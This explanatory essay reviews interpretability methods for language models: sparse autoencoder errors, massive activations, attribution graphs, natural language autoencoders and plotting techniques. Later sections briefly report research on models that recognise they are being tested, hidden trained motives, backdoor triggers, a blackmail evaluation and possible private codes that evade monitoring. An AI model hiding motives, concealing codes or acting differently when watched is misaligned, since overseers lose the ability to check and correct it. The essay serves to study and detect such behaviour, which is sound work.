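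Figures for dark matter can also refer to different quantities. Suppose a dictionary leaves 10% of the variance unexplained, and a linear function predicts half of that. Someone could report the dark matter as 10%, say that half of it is linearly predictable, or report only the remaining 5%. O'Neill and colleagues also test whether a linear function can predict the size of the error without its direction, which gives another number. All of these could be correct, but a reader comparing them across papers might see a disagreement or an improvement that doesn't exist.

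O'Neill and colleagues suggest reducing dark matter by training dictionaries on a single subject. They trained theirs on activations from two Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions with answers. These dictionaries explained roughly 15 to 20% more variance than general-purpose ones of the same size, and the remaining error was smaller and harder to predict linearly. However, a dictionary fitted to medical text may not capture the model's activations on legal or computer text.

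As with a PCA plot, the missing variance may matter more or less than its size suggests. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who isolated a component that held 6 to 7% of the variance of the vectors they used for concepts. When they swapped this component for another concept's, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else. The models are proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no replication. The experiment also didn't test whether dictionaries miss this component.

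### One direction can hide the rest

Delisle and Tan found a simpler reason to distrust a high variance score. In the middle layers of the ten language models they studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component. The cause is *massive activations*, extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, which make other tokens attend to those few. LLaMA-7B's oversized first token appears to be an example.

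A dictionary that rebuilds this one direction well gets a high score almost regardless of what it does elsewhere. To see by how much, let V₁ be the variance along the dominant direction and V₂ the variance in all other directions. Let E₁ and E₂ be the dictionary's squared errors in the same two parts, and let w = V₁/(V₁ + V₂) be the dominant direction's share of the variance. The unexplained fraction is then

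(E₁ + E₂)/(V₁ + V₂) = w · E₁/V₁ + (1 − w) · E₂/V₂

Delisle and Tan measured E₁ at less than 0.3% of the total error, so the first term on the right is negligible. Dividing by 1 − w gives

E₂/V₂ ≈ (unexplained fraction) × 1/(1 − w)

For GPT-2, w is 0.9685, so the factor is 1/(1 − 0.9685), or about 31.7. The dictionary leaves 0.44% of the total variance unexplained. Multiplying that by 31.7 gives 14% of the variance outside the dominant direction, which matches the measured value.

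The table shows this for four of the models. The last column gives the increase in loss when the reconstruction replaces the layer's activations.

| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Variance explained, as usually reported | Unexplained outside the dominant direction | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
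| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

Qwen's dictionary is the best of the four by the usual score and Gemma's is the worst, but Qwen's is the worst on the other two measures. A dictionary that rebuilt only the dominant direction in Qwen would still explain about 99.9% of the variance. Qwen's dictionary misses a third of the remaining variance, but the model doesn't lose a third of its ability. The increase of 0.115 means Qwen gives correct tokens about 11% less probability on average, though an average over ordinary text could hide larger failures on rare inputs.

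Delisle and Tan trained these dictionaries themselves, without rescaling each token's activation. The problem varies among dictionaries released by other groups. For Google's Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction was typically about twice the overall unexplained fraction. For the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, it was at most about 5% higher. OpenAI's dictionaries rescale each token's activation first, which removes most of the effect.

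The first principal component's share of the variance also depends on the layer and the tokens. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, it is only 11%. Leaving out the first token reduces it from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stays at 99.7%. So a reader can't correct a published score without knowing w for the layer and tokens used.

### The most important features are the least stable

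The features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary depend partly on the random numbers that training starts from, as did the results of Locatello and colleagues' disentanglement experiments. According to Delisle and Tan, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of features recurred between two dictionaries trained on the same data from Llama-3-8B. A feature counted as shared if it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some direction in the other dictionary.

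In some models, the features that matter most are less likely than others to recur in another run. Delisle and Tan measured each feature's importance by removing it from the reconstruction and recording how much the loss rose. In GPT-2, about 47% of all features recurred in another run, but only about 5% of the 50 most important did. Results were similar in other models with a strongly dominant direction. In the two Gemma models, where the direction is weaker, around 90% of the top 50 recurred.

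The explanation is that a dictionary can rebuild the dominant direction in many ways. Suppose that direction is (1, 0, 0) and an activation of size a lies along it. One feature pointing the same way, with strength a, rebuilds it exactly. So do these two features, each with strength a:

a(½, √3/2, 0) + a(½, −√3/2, 0) = (a, 0, 0)

The sideways parts cancel. A second run could instead use (½, 0, √3/2) and (½, 0, −√3/2) and also make no error. But the cosine similarity between a feature from the first pair and one from the second is only ¼, so the two runs appear to have found different features. These solutions satisfy TopK equally well, since it limits how many features are active but not how strongly.

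The same example shows why such features look important. If we remove one feature from the first pair, the reconstruction becomes (a/2, ±√3a/2, 0). The error is as long as the original activation, and three quarters of its squared length comes from a sideways part, outside the dominant direction, where the activation was zero. In a massive activation, a is so large that this sideways part overwhelms the ordinary content. Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the sideways part of each top feature, leaving the dominant direction intact. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage from removing the whole feature.

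An importance ranking of this kind therefore mostly identifies features that a particular dictionary depends on, and the model may not use them separately. Shi and colleagues mention a related case in which a dictionary had 593 entries for a direction that had no measurable function after the first token.

The instability also depends on how importance is measured. Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's strength, wherever it was active, with other nonzero strengths it takes, instead of setting it to zero. With this measure, 83% of the top 50 features recurred between runs in GPT-2, but still only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B. The choice of measure therefore explains much of the instability in some models and less in others.

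Individual features may also be less stable than the information they contain jointly. Delisle and Tan cite 2026 work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the spaces spanned by groups of features mostly recur even when the individual features don't. This only partly reassures someone reading a feature list, because its entries are individual features.

### Taking the dominant direction out

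Delisle and Tan correct for this by handling the dominant direction separately. They subtract (v·x)v from each centred activation x, where v is the unit vector in that direction, and train the dictionary on the rest. The model still depends on the removed part, so they add it back to the reconstruction before passing the result to the model.

In the models with unstable top features, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the unexplained variance outside the dominant direction fell from 33% to 22%, and the damage to the model fell by 44%. One likely reason is that the original dictionary used about 63 of its 64 active features on the dominant direction during massive activations. The improvement was much smaller elsewhere. GPT-2's unexplained variance fell only from 14.1% to 13.7%, and across the models, the share of all features that recurred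 stayed between 44 and 68%.

An existing dictionary's feature ranking can be made more stable without retraining, although this doesn't change what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Leaving out the few features that point even slightly along the dominant direction (those with a squared cosine of at least 0.01) gave top-50 lists in which 77.5 to 96% of the features recurred.

The new lists were somewhat more useful too. Delisle and Tan chose five features from each list and copied their strengths from one sentence into another to try to switch the model's preferred verb between "is" and "are". This never worked with the original lists in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After excluding the suspect features, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases respectively.

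Another remedy was a small penalty on the strengths during training. In the example above, the single aligned feature needs a total strength of a and the pair needs 2a, so a penalty should favour the single feature. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of recurring top-50 features from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction. But the number of partly aligned features also rose, from about 65 to 1,300. The runs mostly agreed on the same partly aligned features instead of settling on a single aligned one, so the pair explanation is probably incomplete.

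### From features to a diagram

A feature list describes one layer and doesn't show which features led to the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) connects features across layers in an *attribution graph*. Its arrows link features inside the model, whereas the graphs in the previous section trace influence between pieces of text. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied the method to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

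They begin with a *transcoder*. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds its own input, but a transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, with a sparse list of features in between. In their cross-layer version, a feature found at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

ŷₗ = W₁→ₗ a₁ + W₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Wₗ→ₗ aₗ

Here aₖ is the list of feature strengths at layer k, Wₖ→ₗ holds the directions those features write to layer l, and ŷₗ is the predicted output of the MLP at layer l.

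Replacing all the MLPs with these predictions gives a *replacement model*, a simplified proxy of the kind that Friedman and colleagues tested. For the 18-layer model, the largest version had 10 million features and produced the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The original had completed all of these prompts correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the easiest cases were left out. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Errors in early layers affect all the later ones.

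A proxy whose output differs from the model's half the time isn't a good basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust it separately for each prompt. They add the difference between the true and predicted MLP outputs as *error nodes*. If an MLP outputs 5 and the transcoder predicts 4.2, the error node adds the missing 0.8. They also freeze the attention weights and the divisors the model uses to rescale its activations. The adjusted model then gives exactly the original output for that prompt, but because these adjustments guarantee the match, it isn't evidence that the features are right.

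Freezing these parts also makes it easy to calculate how much one feature contributes to another. The contribution is the first feature's strength times a fixed weight, and the contributions arriving at a feature add up to its input. The researchers draw each active feature, prompt token, error and likely output as a node, with arrows for the contributions.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program keeps the nodes and arrows that most influence the output, typically reducing the nodes by a factor of 10 and the arrows by a factor of 500. The graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers label the features and group similar ones by hand. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to different forms of the word "digital". Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers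 combine the three into one box. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but none of their methods was sufficient.

In the finished diagram, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features for their first letters, and these lead to "DAG". The diagram is clear and plausible, but it depends on a trained approximation, frozen attention, pruning and human judgement.

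### Scoring the diagram

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. To compute both, the researchers take the absolute value of each arrow's weight and rescale the weights so that those into each node add up to 1. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that traces back through features to the words of the prompt rather than to error nodes. The *completeness score* is the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over the graph so that nodes with more influence on the output count more.

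Suppose the output gets 0.8 of its input from a feature and 0.2 from an error node, while the feature gets 0.7 from a word and 0.3 from another error node. The only path from the word to the output has strength 0.8 × 0.7, so the replacement score is 0.56. For completeness, the output has weight 1 and the feature has weight 0.8, which gives

(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.76

Completeness is higher because it gives credit for every explained step, even if the path later runs into an error node.

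On one example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Ordinary transcoders, each confined to one layer, scored 0.37 and 0.78. So even with the better method, 39% of the influence on the output began at an error node.

These are scores before pruning, and a smaller diagram explains less. For another acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The default settings cut it to 55 nodes and lowered the score to 0.70, and a graph of 27 nodes scored 0.58. Pruned nodes count as errors in these scores. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the hand-drawn diagrams that most readers see, because they often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

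### Why error nodes matter

A feature list doesn't show whether its features reconstruct 95% of an activation or 60%. An attribution graph shows the missing part as an error node, placed at the token and layer where it occurs, with arrows to everything it affects. A reader who traces an answer back to an error node knows that the explanation stops there. In *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) warn that graphs may miss important mechanisms when much of the influence comes from error nodes.

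Ameisen and colleagues give an example where this warning is needed. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware but garbled the spelling of the request, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request as harmful. If the graph had left out the error nodes, a reader might have seen a few weak arrows leading to the refusal features and taken them for the whole cause.

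An error node shows where something is missing and how much it matters, but not what it is. It also covers only the transcoder's errors. The graph doesn't mark other omissions, the most serious of which involves attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model copied the letter B, but not how it identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless". Hanna and colleagues cite later work by Kamath and colleagues that tries to add attention to the graphs.

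By default, a graph also leaves out inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that a familiar name switches off. To explain why the model answers a question, a graph may need to show what switched them off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin.

The features may also be narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. A box labelled "say 'during'" can therefore stand for different features on different prompts. Larger transcoders made the features even narrower.

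### Does the model work the way the diagram shows?

The graph describes the adjusted replacement model, which could reach the same output as the original model by different steps. On a prompt about capital cities, for example, a graph made with single-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other through several layers. The cross-layer graph collapsed these repeated steps, which made it easier to read. But if the original model does carry out the repeated steps, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how the model works.

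Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by changing features in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph's predictions. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When they made the same change in the original and adjusted models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. In later layers, the effects differed considerably more, and their sizes could be badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. The researchers conclude that their diagrams may be accurate only at a coarse level. Their case studies also used lenient tests, which usually changed several features at once and used the range of layers where the effect was largest.

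Addition is an example of this coarse accuracy. For 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size but added 9 to 9 for the last digit. This fits the graph well. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

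Even for addition, where the researchers could check every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they found they had mislabelled several features by judging from example texts alone. Labels for vaguer subjects, such as harmful requests, are probably less accurate, and they can't be checked as completely.

Hanna and colleagues reproduced one of Anthropic's best-known examples in Gemma 2 2B. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model appears to identify Texas before answering Austin. The researchers reversed the Texas features and multiplied them by four, then set the California features to ten times their usual strength. The most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Three of the four researchers work at Anthropic, so the test isn't fully independent, but it shows that the method works on a model with public weights. It also shows that the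 features can control the answer at these large multipliers, but it doesn't measure how much they contribute at their normal strength.

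## Is less lost when activations are described in words?

A feature in a list or diagram usually comes with a short label, which readers depend on because a direction in latent space means nothing to them by itself. A newer method uses no feature dictionary and has a language model describe the whole activation in a few paragraphs. Text can express much more than a fixed list of features, but this doesn't mean that less is lost. A description still leaves out much of the activation, and the language model can invent specific details that the activation doesn't support. Such inventions are the typical error of text descriptions, and they are hard to notice when the writing is fluent.

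### A label for each feature

A person or a language model labels a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and writing down what they have in common. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this in 2023 for single neurons in GPT-2. Šekrst and Geld explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a label's score depends on how well it predicts when the neuron is active.

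Suppose a neuron responds to accented letters, and the test set has 10 French passages with accents and 90 English ones without. The labels "French text" and "accented letters" both predict the neuron's activity perfectly. If we add 10 Spanish passages with accents, "French text" misses half the passages that activate the neuron. Bills and colleagues acknowledged that their score can't distinguish a label that captures what a neuron does from one that captures something correlated with it. Even "accented letters" describes only when the neuron is active, and the model might use the neuron for something else.

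### From an activation to text and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a method they developed at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

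The researchers take an activation h from one token in one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and rescale it to length one. They insert it into the verbaliser's prompt at a place where the model would normally find the numbers for a word. The verbaliser, which never sees the original passage, then writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads the description, and a final step (multiplying by a learned matrix and adding a constant) turns its last activation into an estimate ĥ. Training minimises the average of

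‖h − ĥ‖²

over many activations.

Unmodified copies of the model can't do this. They have never received an activation from a later layer in place of a word, so the verbaliser writes nonsense at first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a *warm start*. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages that broke off at random points and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" there in order to predict the next words. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the fraction of variance explained is typically 0.3 to 0.4. Nobody knows what the activations contain, so the summaries are Claude's guesses based on the text. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

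The two models then train together. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small reconstruction error, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from those descriptions. A penalty keeps the descriptions close in style to those the verbaliser wrote just after the warm start. The finished autoencoders explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

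Nothing in the reconstruction error requires readable text. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

### Is the text a private code?

Two models that train together could also develop a code that looks like English, for example by using "lighthouse" to mean French text. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Each change reduced the variance explained only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow during training. Summarising a description in two or three sentences caused a larger reduction, as expected, because it removes information.

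*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar result for an autoencoder built on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Rewording a description without changing its meaning did only 2.1% as much damage as replacing it with the description of a different activation.

Private codes do arise in smaller experiments. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained toy autoencoders on template stories and marketplace scenes in which every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the autoencoder developed false wording that its reconstructor relied on. For the affected facts, the reconstruction depended on the wording in 53 to 89% of cases, compared with 8 to 23% when the reconstructor was trained separately.

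Translation might not expose such a code. If "lighthouse" stands for French text, the French word for lighthouse can stand for it too, as long as the reconstructor can process both languages. The tests on real models are good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but they can't rule out codes based on false content.

### True themes and false details

Many of the details in these descriptions are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check the verbaliser's claims against the passages. About 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for named people or things and 24% for details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that wasn't in the passage.

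Over training, reconstruction improved and the descriptions became more useful for predicting known facts about the model, but the rate of false claims in them stayed roughly flat.

Repetition is a better guide to whether a claim is true. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the descriptions of the last ten tokens in a passage, claims that recurred were more likely to be true. They advise readers to look for themes and repeated claims and to distrust isolated details. But they could check only claims about the input text, so it is not known how often the verbaliser is wrong about the model's own processing.

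One likely cause of false details is that the activation doesn't contain the true ones. Probes that Dingeto trained on activations from Qwen2.5-7B were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic. The warm start trains the verbaliser to write specific sentences, so it may fill the gaps with plausible names and quotations.

### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

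Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing a description could change what the model does. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbaliser's description of the activations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

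The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They rebuilt one activation from the original text, ĥ₁, and one from the edited text, ĥ₂, and added the direction between them to the model's real activation:

h + α‖h‖ · (ĥ₂ − ĥ₁) / ‖ĥ₂ − ĥ₁‖

α sets the strength of the change. When α was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending in "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

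Using the difference between two reconstructions cancels any errors they share. When the researchers instead replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. They suggest that the plan may matter most in another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate. The same replacement worked in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier research had found the plan.

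Adding a "mouse" direction might only make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers were penalised. Adding the resulting direction produced more odd answers than adding a random direction, although neither "reward" nor "penalty" appears in an answer. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

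### Identifying an activation or describing it?

Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a text *identifies* an activation, and that the text may still describe it wrongly. They imagine describing a state as one that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may need only the listed words to find the activation. If we replace the claim about softening bad news with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score changes only as far as the new words change the reconstruction, regardless of whether the claim is true.

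The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let V be the verbaliser, R the reconstructor and s a rule that exchanges descriptions one for one, so that a text about dogs becomes a text about baking. Suppose a new verbaliser applies s to everything it writes, and a new reconstructor reverses s before reading. Then

R(s⁻¹(s(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

and the reconstruction is as good as before, even if every description is now false. This is the same problem as a rotation of the latent space that the next layer undoes. The reconstruction error can't favour the true descriptions, so any preference for them has to come from the warm start, the penalty or the ease with which language models learn to use true text.

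A test on Qwen2.5-7B shows how much the warm start matters. Researchers trained one autoencoder from ordinary summaries and another from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, but a judge model rated only 7.6% of the first verbaliser's claims as true, and 0.7% of the second's. For the first verbaliser, the share of true claims had been 21% after the warm start and fell during further training. That training did remove useless text. When the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, the verbaliser stopped writing it within 100 training steps.

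The false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and that word may have carried much of the information. Qwen2.5-7B is also a small model, and claims about Opus 4.6 were true far more often. Still, two autoencoders had almost equal scores, but one's claims were true ten times as often as the other's.

### What the interventions establish

Šekrst and Geld accept that editing "rabbit" changed the model's behaviour, but reply that the edited word identifies a different region of the latent space, and that the model's output, rather than the reconstruction score, shows what the state does. They also point out that the state in the reward experiment could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, all of which might respond to the edit in the same way.

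Šekrst and Geld interpret another test similarly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions and found that removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones. Removing false claims related to the passage also did more damage than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld think this suggests that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the passage's subject, and true claims are usually the closest. Both trends were noisy, and all the deleted claims were about the input text.

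The objection is sound about the score, but Šekrst and Geld go too far when they call the score "completely insensitive" to what a text says about a state's role, because they also accept that words about that role can change the reconstruction. The size of this effect in practice has not yet been measured.

The objection also allows that other evidence can confirm some descriptions. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. In another case, the model reported 491 after a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 itself, and an attribution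 graph supported this.

### How many claims does the score depend on?

Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B verbaliser, changed each to a false alternative and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. Using the middle of three thresholds, it got worse for about 2% of the claims. This figure is a lower bound, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But paraphrasing had little effect on the score, while masking the content words lowered it sharply, so it seems to depend mostly on the general subject.

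Denamganaï tested Šekrst and Geld's distinction more directly by using the reconstructor to score descriptions. The reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each description, and the score was the cosine similarity between the rebuilt activation and the real one. In each of 40 conversations, the right description was compared with eight descriptions of other activations, and it scored higher in all 320 comparisons. When it was compared with a copy that had one claim changed, it scored higher only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. With 35 such comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that result could easily be due to chance.

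Denamganaï's test relies on the verbaliser's original description being true. But many specific claims are false, so some of the altered copies probably had one false claim swapped for another. The result is stronger evidence that single claims barely affect the reconstruction than that the reconstructor can't distinguish true claims from false ones. Dingeto and Denamganaï both tested autoencoders for the same small model, and larger ones may do better.

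### More than a guess about the passage

In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether the verbaliser merely guesses what the passage said and writes something plausible about it. They used twelve models, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. Models fine-tuned from the same original received the same prompts, which contained none of the three words. The verbaliser named a model's own secret word at 12 to 25% of positions in these prompts and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was identical, the difference must have come from the activations.

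Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested activations that no passage had produced. They applied calculations such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" to activations from four open models and gave the results to the verbalisers. When they used the activations at the words themselves, the expected word, such as "queen", appeared in 80 to 87% of descriptions. The subtracted word almost never appeared. When the activation for the third word ("woman") never led to the expected word on its own, the combined activation still did 77 to 82% of the time.

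The two papers share several authors, but their different experiments both support the conclusion that the descriptions contain information from the activation that the verbaliser couldn't have got by reconstructing the input. But naming a word is a form of identification, so these results don't show that the verbaliser can correctly explain what a state does.

### When there is no answer to check

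Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld object that readers may take such descriptions of activations for testimony. Anthropic does warn in the announcement that the descriptions can be wrong, and that claims about a model's reasoning are harder to check than claims about its input.

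This matters most when researchers look for something a model represents but doesn't write. On 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, the descriptions suggested that Claude recognised it was being tested, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, or pushed activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, this measure generally changed as expected.

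Šekrst and Geld reply that these checks show only that some state differs between tests and ordinary use. It might represent artificial wording or a benchmark's format rather than a belief about being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves don't treat the percentages as a measure of how strongly the model believes anything.

In another experiment, an AI auditor tried to identify a hidden motive that researchers had trained a model to pursue. The auditor had no access to the training data that had implanted the motive. According to Anthropic, it succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The researchers could score these attempts because they knew the motive, which they wouldn't for an ordinary model. Šekrst and Geld suggest editing individual claims about what a state does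 and testing whether the resulting direction changes the model's behaviour as the claim predicts.

### What the text leaves out

A description that explains 60 to 80% of the variance leaves 20 to 40% unexplained, and the score doesn't measure how much the missing part matters. The small component that Gurnee and colleagues isolated mattered far out of proportion to its share of the variance, and a description could omit a similar component and still score well.

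The model may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. A model with a backdoor may be unable to name the trigger, even if other methods can detect it in the activations. The descriptions also don't show the shape of a representation, such as the circle formed by the days of the week, or how representations combine across layers.

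Each description covers only one token and one layer. Writing hundreds of tokens for every activation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually describe a sample. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail someone, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. Descriptions of 50 randomly chosen tokens detected this suspicion less often than reading the model's answer did, and even descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. Torrielli and colleagues found that tokens chosen by their place in the conversation's format worked much better on three of their four data sets. They counted a success when at least one description was relevant to the audit, and describing 5% of tokens retained 95.8% of the success rate of describing them all.

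## How can a display keep what its reader needs?

A description can account for 70% of an activation's variance and still omit the fact its reader wanted. Maps, heatmaps and feature lists can fail in the same way. Someone who knows the reader's question in advance can reduce this risk by plotting different directions, changing how a map places its points, linking dots to the data behind them, or training a model whose internal numbers already have names.

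### Plotting the direction that matters

In the three-number layer from the first section, the sign of the third coordinate determines the model's answer, but a plot of the top two principal components leaves that coordinate out. An analyst who didn't know this could train a linear probe to predict the model's answer from the activations. With enough data, the probe would put nearly all its weight on the third coordinate. If v is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length one, the analyst can place each activation h at

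v·h

along the horizontal axis, which separates the two answers. The vertical axis could be the direction of greatest variance at right angles to v, so that the plot still shows how widely the activations spread.

But a clean separation can be an artefact of training. In d dimensions, a linear probe can perfectly separate up to d + 1 points, whatever their labels, unless the points line up in some special way. LLaMA-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a probe can separate up to 4,097 of them. Someone could label 1,000 activations by tossing a coin, train a probe on those labels, and see two distinct groups when plotting the activations along the probe's direction. The groups would overlap in a plot of activations the probe wasn't trained on.

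A probe can find information the model doesn't use, even if it passes tests on new activations. Suppose two numbers in a layer both indicate whether a text is in French. The first is slightly noisy and the second is exact, but the next layer multiplies the second by zero. A probe will rely on the second number because it gives better predictions, and those predictions will hold up on new texts. The plot will then show a part of the activation that has no effect on the model's output.

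An analyst can test whether a direction affects the model's output by moving activations along it and running the rest of the model. By this test, a plot meant to show the time of day in Llama-3.1-8B should use the separate direction for early and late that Gupta and colleagues found, rather than the weekday circle, even if the circle looks neat.

The analyst could also search from the start for a direction by its effect on the output. This can mislead too, as with the disputed direction in GPT-2's MLP layer, so it is safer to compare the direction's effect with the effect of copying the whole layer before choosing an axis.

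Even a well-chosen direction shows only the property it was chosen for. A plot that separates French from other languages, for example, may not distinguish computer code from other text. Principal components and neighbour maps are better for finding properties nobody thought to look for.

### One point in two places

Neighbour maps have a different weakness, because they can't always place a point near all of its neighbours. The word "jaguar" may be close to "lion" and "tiger" in a latent space, and also close to "Ford" and "Volvo". If the animals and the cars are far apart, a map has to put "jaguar" with one group or somewhere between them. The proofs that a flat map can't keep all neighbours assume that each point has a single position. *When One Point Is Not Enough* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2026) drops that assumption.

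Their method starts from the network of neighbours that UMAP builds before it draws anything. It first thins the network, mostly by removing links between points that are well connected by other routes. Then, for each point, it looks at the part of the network within two steps and checks whether removing the point would split that part into separate pieces. Without "jaguar", the animals and the cars are no longer connected, so "jaguar" gets one copy for each group. If another chain of words within two steps connected the groups, "jaguar" would keep a single position.

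Further rules prevent needless copies. For example, a group gets no copy if it has only one point, or if the total weight of its links to the ambiguous point is less than a chosen share (usually 5%) of the strongest group's total. UMAP then lays out the altered network. The copies appear as crosses, and selecting one draws dashed lines to the others.

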